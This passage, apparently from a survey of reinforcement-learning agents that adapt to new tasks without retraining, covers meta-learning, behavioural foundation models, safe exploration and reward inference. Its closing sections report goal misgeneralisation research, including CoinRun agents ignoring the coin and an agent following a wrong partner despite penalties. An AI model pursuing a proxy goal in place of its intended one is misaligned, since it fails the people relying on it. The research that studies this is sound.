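Hu and colleagues solved this by choosing practice goals that were rare in the data so far. In the simplest version, a state that has come up a tenth as often as another is ten times as likely to become the next goal. Together with the penalty, this gave the agent broader experience and more natural movement. The policies worked on a real quadruped without further training.

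## How far adaptation without training reaches beyond the training tasks

Belief-FB handled unseen wind directions because it had trained on directions on either side of them. Many new tasks don't lie between training tasks, and how well an agent with fixed weights handles them depends on what is new about the task.

A new task can differ from the training tasks in three ways. It can give a familiar parameter a new value, such as a corridor of seven cells after training on corridors of three to five. It can combine familiar rules in a new way, such as swapped controls and slippery floors that the agent has met separately but never together. Or it can contain a new kind of rule, such as a door that opens only after the agent has pressed "left" twice. The boundaries are blurred, because a rich enough language for writing rules can express almost any new rule as a new combination of the language's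 parts. But agents have performed quite differently in the three cases.

### New values of familiar parameters

FB with memory performed fairly well at twice the normal mass and damping, although it had trained only on values up to 1.5 times normal. Grigsby and colleagues tested a comparable change in the reward. Their agent starts at the centre of a plane and must reach a hidden goal while wind pushes it in a hidden direction. Training covered every wind direction but included no goals in the upper-left quadrant.

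They compared an ordinary meta-reinforcement-learning agent with MetaBFM, their combination of meta-reinforcement learning and a behavioural foundation model. MetaBFM's policy has two settings, α and β, and during training it learns to choose actions that maximise

(1 − α) Q_SF + α Q_R.

Q_SF is the value that successor features give for the current task vector, which the agent keeps refitting to the rewards it has received. Q_R is an ordinary value estimate, and β sets how much weight it gives to the training tasks' rewards relative to an exploration bonus. With α = β = 1, the policy behaves like an ordinary meta-learner. With α = β = 0, it relies on the task vector, and with α = 1 and β = 0, it explores.

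MetaBFM nearly matched the ordinary agent on goals in the three quadrants used in training. With the task vector, it did much better than the ordinary agent on goals in the quadrant left out of training. The ordinary agent had probably learned where training goals tend to be, which saves time on familiar tasks but misleads it on others.

MetaBFM also kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although it had trained on series of three. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that it can do this because it estimates the reward outside the network's weights. Fitting a vector to observed rewards works the same way with 30 episodes of data as with three, whereas a network trained to interpret three episodes may not be able to use more.

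### New combinations of familiar rules

The best-known test of new combinations used DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained it in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that the agent sees in first person. Each task has a layout, a goal and "production rules", which determine what happens when a condition is met. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to find out which objects to combine, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs.

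These parts allow more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. The agent is a large transformer trained much as in RL². In training, it had one to six attempts at each task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds.

The agent's score improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt did not make them worse. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose at least as steeply over the first few attempts as that of human players. The players complained of lag, so the comparison is a better measure of how fast each improved than of who was better.

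The Adaptive Agent failed a few of the hand-designed tasks that the human players solved. One required the player to use an object as a tool for moving another, which is extremely rare in XLand. The agent therefore recombined familiar rules well but struggled with a kind of solution it had hardly ever practised.

Bauer and colleagues also varied the training to find out what the agent's ability depended on.

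- **Task diversity.** Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million. The gap was wider for a larger network, which suggests that large networks can overfit even to hundreds of millions of tasks.
- **Curriculum.** Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. One filter kept tasks on which the agent's results differed suitably from those of a policy that did nothing. Another kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to have most left to gain. Both did far better than random sampling, and the archive was the better of the two when the agent had many attempts.
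- **Model size.** Larger transformers, from 6 million to 265 million parameters, scored higher, especially after several attempts and on the tasks where scores were lowest. But the largest did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. It overtook the smaller network only after spending its first four billion steps partly imitating a trained agent of that size.
- **Memory.** A plain recurrent network adapted poorly, and most of the shortfall disappeared when it could look back at stored activations. Longer memories helped further.

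Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Agents trained with up to 24 kept improving for longer. A longer memory added to this gain, but only when agents also had the extra attempts in training. Each comparison used one training run per setting, and the settings differed between comparisons, so the results don't show which factor matters most.

XLand-MiniGrid keeps much of XLand's variety but replaces the 3D world with small grids, which makes experiments orders of magnitude faster. According to *ARM-FM* (2025), it generates tasks from a formal language of goals, rules and starting positions for objects. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) uses it to test an agent that sets its own practice goals. The designer still has to decide which features of a state can serve as a goal, and Pappalardo notes that this choice affects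 how hard the benchmark's own goals will be. Success on XLand-MiniGrid mostly shows that an agent can handle new combinations of the same elements, because training and test tasks usually share the same language.

### New kinds of rule

Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, comes closer to testing new kinds of task. In its ML45 version, the agent trains on 45 skills and is then tested on five others. The smaller ML10 version also holds out skills for testing. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of over 50% on the held-out skills of both versions, up to about 40 percentage points above earlier methods. MetaBFM, by contrast, failed on ML45's five held-out skills, both when it used the task vector and when it behaved like an ordinary meta-learner.

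METTA also blurs the line between remembering and training. Its memory is a small network whose weights M change by one gradient step after every observation. From each observation METTA computes two summaries, k and v, and the memory learns to predict v from k:

ℓ(M) = ½‖f_M(k) − v‖², M ← M − η∇ℓ(M).

For example, if M is a single number that starts at 0 and f_M(k) = M × k, then with k = 1, v = 2 and η = 0.5, M moves to 1 after the first step and to 1.5 if the same observation recurs. All the other weights stay fixed. The memory resets at the start of each episode, but the agent keeps a short summary of every earlier episode. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, these updates don't directly aim to raise the reward and don't last beyond the episode.

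The updates clearly help when the agent has to discover where its goal is. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, performance on new tasks fell sharply when Najar and colleagues switched the updates off. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent without updates still performed worse than the agent with them after 25 episodes.

On ML10, however, switching the updates off made almost no difference, so the updates can't explain METTA's success on new skills there. The agent sees the goal's position in ML10 and mainly has to work out which skill the task needs. Its internal summaries of the test tasks were also close to those of related training tasks. Both findings fit an agent that reuses the nearest skill it already knows. An average success rate of just over 50% could also come from succeeding almost every time at some skills and failing at the rest.

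MetaBFM's other tests suggest that it struggled with new skills rather than new goals. Grigsby and colleagues trained it on 10,000 variants of a two-legged walker, with walking as the only reward. They then tested it on walking backwards, crouching, and walking while crouching, all in new bodies. The ordinary meta-learner did not respond to the new rewards. MetaBFM kept improving well past the two episodes it had trained on, because its reward-free training had given it a wide range of movements. It also learned to reach hidden targets in all 50 Meta-World environments, including the five whose own tasks it could not do. The language models that solve ARC-AGI-3 have adapted to stranger rules, but they start with far broader knowledge and often write the rules down.

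### When the task changes partway through

In all of these tests, the task stays the same while the agent adapts, so a longer history is always better evidence. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that this stops being true if the task can change. Old experience then describes an earlier task, and an agent that relies on it will very confidently take the wrong actions.

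Suppose the agent in the slippery corridor, where one press in five goes the wrong way, presses buttons ten times under normal controls and gets the expected result eight times. Each expected move multiplies the odds that the controls are normal by four, and each unexpected one divides them by four, so the odds reach 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1. If the controls are then swapped, the agent needs about ten more presses on average to return to even odds. After a hundred presses under normal controls, it would need about a hundred more. The agent calculates the odds correctly, but it is slow to detect the swap because it assumes that the controls never change.

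An agent that allows a 1% chance of a swap before every press does much better. Its odds never rise above about 300 to 1, so three surprising moves in a row are enough to reverse its belief. It will sometimes switch wrongly, since three slips in a row happen 0.8% of the time. How quickly an agent should discount old evidence therefore depends on how often the task changes.

Forgetting can also be a mistake. If the controls alternate between two settings, the agent should keep what it learned about each and work out which one now applies. Run and Ding therefore classify changes by what changes, whether the change is sudden, gradual or repeated, and how easily the agent can detect it. For example, a change to the reward alters what earlier feedback means, while remapping the buttons alters what each action does.

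OpenAI's robot hand recovered from sudden changes in its physics, so a network with fixed weights can adjust to new dynamics to some extent. But Run and Ding find that many evaluations measure only success on held-out tasks or average improvement with a longer history. They recommend measuring how quickly an agent recovers after a change, and how much less reward it earns than an agent that always follows the best policy for the current task. They also suggest giving the agent outdated experience to test whether it ignores that experience.

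### The risk of harm while exploring

An agent that learns a task by trying things can do damage before it has learned anything. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called SCARED. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the user sets a budget δ for the total cost of an episode. The agent has to maximise its reward over K episodes while keeping the expected cost of each, including the first, within δ.

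During training, SCARED maximises

E[total reward] − λ Σₖ max(0, E[costₖ] − δ),

where costₖ is the total cost of episode k. The maximum prevents a safe episode from making up for a dangerous one. With a budget of 10 and two episodes that cost 16 and 4, the overspend and the saving would otherwise cancel out. Here the penalty is 6λ. The algorithm then raises λ in proportion to the worst overspend, so the penalty grows until every episode stays within the budget. The policy also receives the remaining budget as an input, so the user can change how cautious it is without retraining it.

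The tests of SCARED included simulated robots and a version of the Dark Room with obstacles, and they placed goals and obstacles in arrangements outside those used in training. As the agent's history grew, its reward rose and its costs fell, and it took more risks when it had a larger budget. SCARED outperformed both a version of Algorithm Distillation adapted for safety and methods that update their weights.

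Moeini and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if this procedure converges to a policy, that policy is the best one that respects the budget. The proof concerns expected costs, so a single episode can still exceed the budget. It also doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on one set of tasks will be safe on a new one. If the agent can discover a new hazard only by running into it, the first episode always carries some risk.

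### Searching among behaviours the agent already has

Even when only the reward has changed, a behavioural foundation model often picks a policy that is not the best it could produce. Its features may describe the reward poorly, or its data may contain few of the states that earn reward. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) keeps the policy's weights fixed and uses a few episodes of practice to search for a better task vector z.

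Their simplest method, LoLA, starts from the vector the model inferred and tries several random variations of it. For each one, it runs the policy for 100 or 250 steps, adds up the rewards and adds the model's estimate of the rewards after that. It then moves towards the variations that did better than the average of the others. If three vectors score 5, 8 and 11, the one that scored 11 is 4.5 above the average of the other two, so the search moves towards it and away from the one that scored 5.

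Sikchi and colleagues tested four pretrained models on 64 tasks. Searching for z improved scores by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes. One search method, LoLA, gained about 10% on the simpler bodies and 40% on a humanoid in 20 episodes, without the early drop in performance that fine-tuning often causes. However, LoLA needs to restart the simulation from states it visited earlier, which is rarely possible with a real robot. Another method, ReLA, doesn't need these restarts. It trains a small network to correct the model's value estimates for the part of the reward that the features miss, then adjusts z to raise the corrected value. Its performance fell at first in one of the environments.

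Updating all of the policy's weights with TD3 made performance drop much further. On the humanoid, the policy lost its abilities within a few steps of training and did not recover quickly.

Jeen also had little success with ordinary fine-tuning. After 250,000 steps of new experience on one simulated walker task, no version of conservative FB consistently beat its starting score. When Jeen trained the policy only on that task's vector, performance collapsed. Models pretrained on poor data and then given good data improved no faster than models trained from scratch.

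Searching for z can work where updating every weight fails, partly because the vector has at most a few hundred components while the policy network has millions of weights. A few episodes therefore provide far more information per number to be learned. Nearby vectors also tend to produce competent behaviour, because training covered many of them. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor has learned to go to any cell on request and wrongly picks cell 3 when the reward is in cell 4. It can try cell 4 in the next episode. If it instead adjusts its action in each cell separately, it may lose the ability to move right from cell 2. The search also leaves the stored policies intact, so the agent can always return to its original choice.

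Jeen's result is probably also due to FB's training loss ignoring rewards, which means further training doesn't push the agent towards the task. It only teaches the agent more about the states it visits, and an agent that practises one task visits a narrow range of them.

Searching for the vector z can only find behaviour the model has already learned. Sikchi and colleagues tested it only on new rewards, with the dynamics fixed. If new dynamics require a movement that no z produces, some of the model's weights have to change.

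### Correcting the task vector from old data

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, search for z without any new practice. FB computes the task vector as an average over its training data, so the vector describes the reward well in states that are common in the data and may describe it poorly elsewhere. Their method, ZOL, estimates how often each candidate policy would visit each recorded state and action, compared with how often they appear in the data. FB already contains this ratio:

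w(s, a) ≈ (1 − γ) E[F(s₀, a₀, z)]ᵀ B(s, a),

where the average is over starting states s₀ and the policy's first actions a₀. In this version, B depends on actions as well as states. ZOL then estimates the policy's return as the average of w × r over the data, and adjusts z to raise it.

In the three-cell corridor, where one press ends the episode, half the recorded steps end at C. A policy that always goes right ends there every time, so its ratio is 2 for C and 0 for A. (The factor 1 − γ isn't needed for one-step episodes.) If the reward at C is 1, the estimate is ½ × 2 × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1, which is correct.

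Because w is linear in B, the average of w × r is, up to a constant, FB's prediction of the return from the starting states. The basic form of ZOL therefore searches for the policy with the highest predicted return, instead of assuming that the inferred vector already gives that policy. If FB were exact, the inferred vector's policy would be just as good. Since FB isn't exact, ZOL keeps the ratios positive, makes them average 1 and penalises extreme ratios and large changes in z. It works best with few search steps, probably because a longer search starts to exploit FB's errors.

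The table compares ZOL's average scores with those of the methods it builds on, for 16 control tasks and eight harder datasets of maze and manipulation tasks.

| Method | New practice on the task | Control tasks (return) | Maze and manipulation (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB | None | 592.5 | 0.45 |
| ReLA | Yes | 585.8 | 0.39 |
| LoLA | Yes, with restarts | 616.9 | 0.42 |
| ZOL | None | 627.2 | 0.47 |

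ZOL improved on FB by about 6% on the control tasks and very little on the others, where results varied a lot. In this comparison, LoLA improved on FB by only 4% on the control tasks, and ReLA did slightly worse than FB. Sikchi and colleagues had reported gains of 10–30% on similar tasks. Differences in models, settings and ways of averaging may all have contributed to the discrepancy.

### The missing comparisons

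None of these experiments shows whether an agent with a limited number of attempts should rely on its memory, search for a task vector or train its weights. To find out, researchers would have to give all three kinds of agent the same training data and the same number of steps on each new task. They would also have to count restarts and reward-labelled data in each method's budget. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar criticism of the best-known meta-learning methods, which researchers tested on different benchmarks and often with poorly defined measures.

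Methods given the same number of episodes can still use different amounts of computation. On Sikchi and colleagues' hardware, LoLA processed about 2,200 steps per second and ReLA about 14. Bauer and colleagues came close to comparing the Adaptive Agent with fine-tuning, since they measured its scores against those of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. But that copy was meant to represent unlimited practice, so its scores don't show what fine-tuning would achieve in 13 attempts.

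The two Meta-World results also need a controlled comparison, because MetaBFM began with recorded experience from a training run that lasted several days, while METTA learned from its own experience with a different algorithm. Training both methods on the same data and reporting results for each held-out skill separately would show whether METTA's memory helps with new skills.

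## How the agent learns what the new reward is

An agent needs some evidence of what a new reward is to pursue it, and the four positions rely on different kinds of evidence. A single robust policy either observes its goal, as OpenAI's robot hand observed each target position, or learns nothing about the new reward. Successor features and FB need a formula for the reward, a sample of states with their rewards, a goal, or a demonstration. An agent that infers its task from experience relies on the rewards it receives while acting. A planner needs a reward function to apply to the states it predicts, and in ARC-AGI-3 it has to guess that function.

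### Formulas and labelled states

If the reward is a robot's forward speed, a computer can quickly label every recorded state with its reward. Labelling is much slower when a person has to judge each state, for instance by deciding from a photograph whether a shirt is neatly folded. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* that the usual FB procedure takes 50,000 labelled states. At five seconds each, a person would need about 69 hours to label them for one task.

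The agent then looks for the task vector z whose predicted rewards, φ(s)ᵀz, have the smallest average squared error on those states. Sikchi and colleagues, who introduced LoLA and ReLA, point out that z can lose all information about the task. If the reward is orthogonal to the features, the best fit predicts zero reward everywhere.

Even when the features are good enough, common states can outweigh important ones in the fit. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells in a task that never ends. Its only feature is the cell number, so its fitted reward has to be a straight line. Arriving in cells 1 to 5 earns 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 1. If all five cells are equally common in the data, the line rises by 0.12 per cell, and the agent correctly goes right. If cell 5 is twenty times rarer than each other cell, the line falls by about 0.07 per cell, so the agent goes left and earns only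 0.3 a step.

With equal data, the line gives the wrong reward in four of the five cells, but the agent loses no return. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the lost return is at most the largest error in the fitted reward multiplied by a measure of how much the agent's visits differ from the best policy's. If either factor is zero, the agent does as well as possible, but least squares is designed to reduce only the reward error.

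BLS starts from the least-squares vector and sorts the labelled states into a high-reward and a low-reward group. It then adjusts z to push the predicted rewards of the two groups apart, with a penalty for moving far from the original predictions. This takes about a second. On maze and manipulation tasks, BLS raised average success from 40.8% to 44.8% with FB and from 32.6% to 45.3% with TD-JEPA. Across five kinds of features, it averaged 35.1%, compared with 28.7% for least squares. LoLA and ReLA scored 27.7% and 20.8%, although they had 20 episodes of practice on each task. These tasks give a reward only for success, so many of those episodes probably provided little information.

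Adding features doesn't solve the problem. Tu and colleagues varied the number of HILP features in one maze while keeping the number of labels fixed.

| Number of features | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with least squares | 74.3% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| Success with BLS | 87.7% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

Least squares probably does worse because it estimates more numbers from the same labels. BLS does much better, but the user has to choose the strength of its penalty. A weak penalty works well when rewards are rare, and a strong one when they arrive at every step.

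### Choosing which states to label

The method of Rupf and colleagues, OpTI-BFM, starts with no labels and collects them while the agent acts. After every step, it fits a vector ẑ to the rewards received so far and works out which other vectors are still plausible. The agent then follows the policy that would earn the most under any plausible vector. This means choosing z to maximise

ψ(s, z)ᵀẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z)),

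where ψ(s, z) is the successor features of policy π_z from the current state, and V is a matrix that grows as the agent collects labels. The first term favours policies that already look good. The second, weighted by β, favours policies that lead to features the agent knows little about.

On three simulated bodies, the agent matched the performance it gets from the usual 50,000 labels within five episodes, or 5,000 steps. It can use even fewer labels by asking for one only when its informativeness, which Rupf and colleagues measure as log(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ), exceeds a threshold. For example, in a corridor with one feature per cell, if V starts as the identity matrix and the threshold is 0.1, the agent would ask for nine labels in each cell and then stop. In their easier tasks, this variant performed as well with less than a tenth of the labels. A higher threshold reduces the number of labels but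 requires more episodes.

The agent has to act before it knows its task, so it may perform poorly or even dangerously in early episodes. The average loss per episode is guaranteed to shrink towards zero only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, apart from random noise, and the successor features are accurate. Otherwise, some loss may remain in every episode, however many labels the agent collects.

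### Goals, demonstrations and language

A goal state is only one example, and FB can turn it directly into a task vector. Tu and colleagues tested how much the agent gains from receiving the goal. With HILP features, an agent that received the goal state succeeded in 37.7% of attempts. An agent that inferred the task from labelled states succeeded in 31.1% with least squares and 39.1% with BLS, so better inference eliminated the advantage of receiving the goal on average.

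A goal state doesn't specify what the agent should avoid on the way, or whether it should stay after arriving. It can also include irrelevant details. If the goal is a photograph of a robot by a door with one arm raised, the agent can't tell from the photograph whether the arm's position matters.

A demonstration shows how to reach a goal as well as what the goal is. *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) turns a demonstration into a task vector by rewarding states in proportion to how much more common they are in the demonstration than in the training data. With this reward, FB's task vector is the average backward vector of the demonstrated states, so the agent needs no labels or further training.

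This only approximates imitation because matching a pattern of state visits may not reduce to maximising a sum of rewards, as Bagatella and colleagues point out. A demonstration also leaves its purpose unclear. For example, someone who walks to a window may want to open it or look outside.

RLZero uses demonstrations to turn language into behaviour:

1. A video model takes an instruction such as "do lunges" and generates a short video of the agent's body doing it. The model trains on recordings of the agent, without captions, and relies on an existing network that already links videos with text.
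2. For each frame, an image-matching network finds the most similar frame in the agent's recorded experience. It compares several consecutive frames, since a single one doesn't show speed.
3. The agent treats the matching states as a demonstration and computes a task vector from them.

Sikchi and colleagues tested this with 25 instructions and five runs of each. The language model GPT-4o compared each result with that of a baseline policy, and rated RLZero better in 104 of the 125 comparisons. GenRL, which trains a new policy for each instruction, beat the baseline in 96. This difference is small, especially with a language model as the judge. RLZero's speed advantage is much clearer, because it needed about 25 seconds per instruction and GenRL needed three to five hours. RLZero can also skip the first step and copy a video of a person or of a cat doing a handstand.

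An instruction such as "run like a human" doesn't specify the speed or most of the movement, so the video model fills them in. The user can watch the generated video to see what the agent will attempt. Some attempts fail during video generation because the small video model can't depict the action. Others fail because the network matches the background instead of the body or confuses a walker's head with its legs.

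### When several rewards fit the evidence

Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best behaviour, so FB ignores the length of its task vector. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it either if the episode never ends, but the constant matters if the episode ends when the agent reaches the reward. In the three-cell corridor with a reward of 1 at C, an extra 1 per step would make it best to move between A and B forever, which earns 10 in total with a discount of 0.9. Going straight to C would earn 2.

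Di Ventura and colleagues note that this makes the task description ambiguous. The ambiguity is harmless if the possible rewards all lead to the same behaviour everywhere the agent will go, but it matters if they match on the states the agent has seen and differ elsewhere. Suppose the agent knows that cell 3 gives a reward of 0 and cell 4 gives 1. The reward may rise towards the right, which would make cell 5 best. Cell 4 may instead be the only target, or all even-numbered cells may give 1, which would make cell 2 as good as cell 4. A label of 0 for cell 5 would rule out the first possibility but not separate the other two.

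With 50 independent features, the agent needs at least 50 labelled states to determine the task vector. More labels don't help if they all come from similar states.

### A competent agent with the wrong goal

Ordinary training has the same weakness. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

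This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something that only coincided with the reward in training. The reward function was correct and never changed. The agent could not tell from the training levels whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching the end of the level.

An average score can hide this failure. In a later (2023) study of the same game, *CoinRun*, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50%. It could therefore have got nearly all of those coins just by running into them on its way through the level.

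Langosco and colleagues then found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. The same approach was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that had always been in the top right corner during training. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent still relied on the cheese's location unless the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, so these examples did less to change its strategy than a coin in the middle of a level did.

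The agent may not have one consistent wrong goal. The CoinRun agent had a policy network that chose its actions and a second network that estimated future reward. The second network's estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy went straight through it in all 114 cases.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found similar failures in quite different systems.

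| System | Situation in training | What changed | What it then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that collects apples and can use shields against monsters | Episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present | Episodes lasted 200 steps, and the monsters often ran out | Kept collecting shields and missed apples |
| Agent that earns rewards by chopping trees | It chopped so slowly that chopping faster always paid | Its own skill improved | Cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time |
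| Gopher, a language model | Its ten examples were sums with two unknown values | A sum had no unknown values, such as 6 + 2 | Asked for the value of 6 before answering |

The tree-chopping agent shows that this can happen without anyone altering the environment, since an agent can create an unfamiliar situation by getting better at its task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most of these examples were designed to produce the failure, so they don't show how common it is.

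### Whether seeing the reward is enough

Training used the reward to adjust the CoinRun policy's weights, but the policy's only input was the screen. If the reward changes after training and the screen doesn't, such a policy can't respond to the change, however long it plays.

A memory doesn't help an agent learn the new reward if it contains no rewards. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of the five-cell corridor and has 20 steps. One end cell, equally likely to be either, gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends there. An agent that can't see its rewards averages at most 9.5, because it can be at only one end at a time. An agent that sees them can go to the right-hand end and cross to the other if it gets no reward, which earns 17 on average.

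Giving the policy its past rewards as an input makes adaptation possible but doesn't guarantee it, as another of Shah and colleagues' examples shows. An agent that received its past rewards had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy. Following the partner had always earned rewards in training, so the agent probably never had to learn what to do when it didn't. The ordinary meta-learner that Grigsby and colleagues trained only on walking ignored new rewards in much the same way.

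A better solution is to vary the reward or the situation in training, so that an agent that ignores its rewards does badly. Shah and colleagues confirmed that more varied levels prevent the failure in CoinRun, and the sphere-visiting agent's designers suggest training it with a wider range of partners. But the designer has to vary the features that the agent could mistake for the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in many different mazes. When they offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, because nothing in training had separated colour from shape. Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate every such feature, because so much about the world stays fixed during training.

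OpTI-BFM avoids part of the problem because it calculates its task vector from the rewards it receives, so a new reward changes the vector even if nothing similar occurred in training. It can still be slow to adapt. Rupf and colleagues had a simulated walker learn one target speed for 10,000 steps and then gradually changed the target. The agent struggled to keep up when it weighted all past rewards equally. It did better when it gave older rewards less weight, but if their weight fell too fast, it remained too uncertain and could settle on poor behaviour.

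Fitting a task vector also doesn't remove the ambiguity in CoinRun. Suppose one feature marks the coin, another marks the end of the level, and the two have always appeared together, with a reward of 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data exactly. The smallest such weights are ½ and ½, which make the coin and the end of the level equally attractive when they are in different places.

This agent can measure its uncertainty about the reward. After 100 labels from states with both features, the formula for a label's value gives about 0.01 for another label of the same kind and about 0.41 for a label on the first coin away from the end of the level. An agent that requests informative labels would therefore ask about that coin, but only if its features distinguish the coin from the end of the level and someone is still there to supply the reward.
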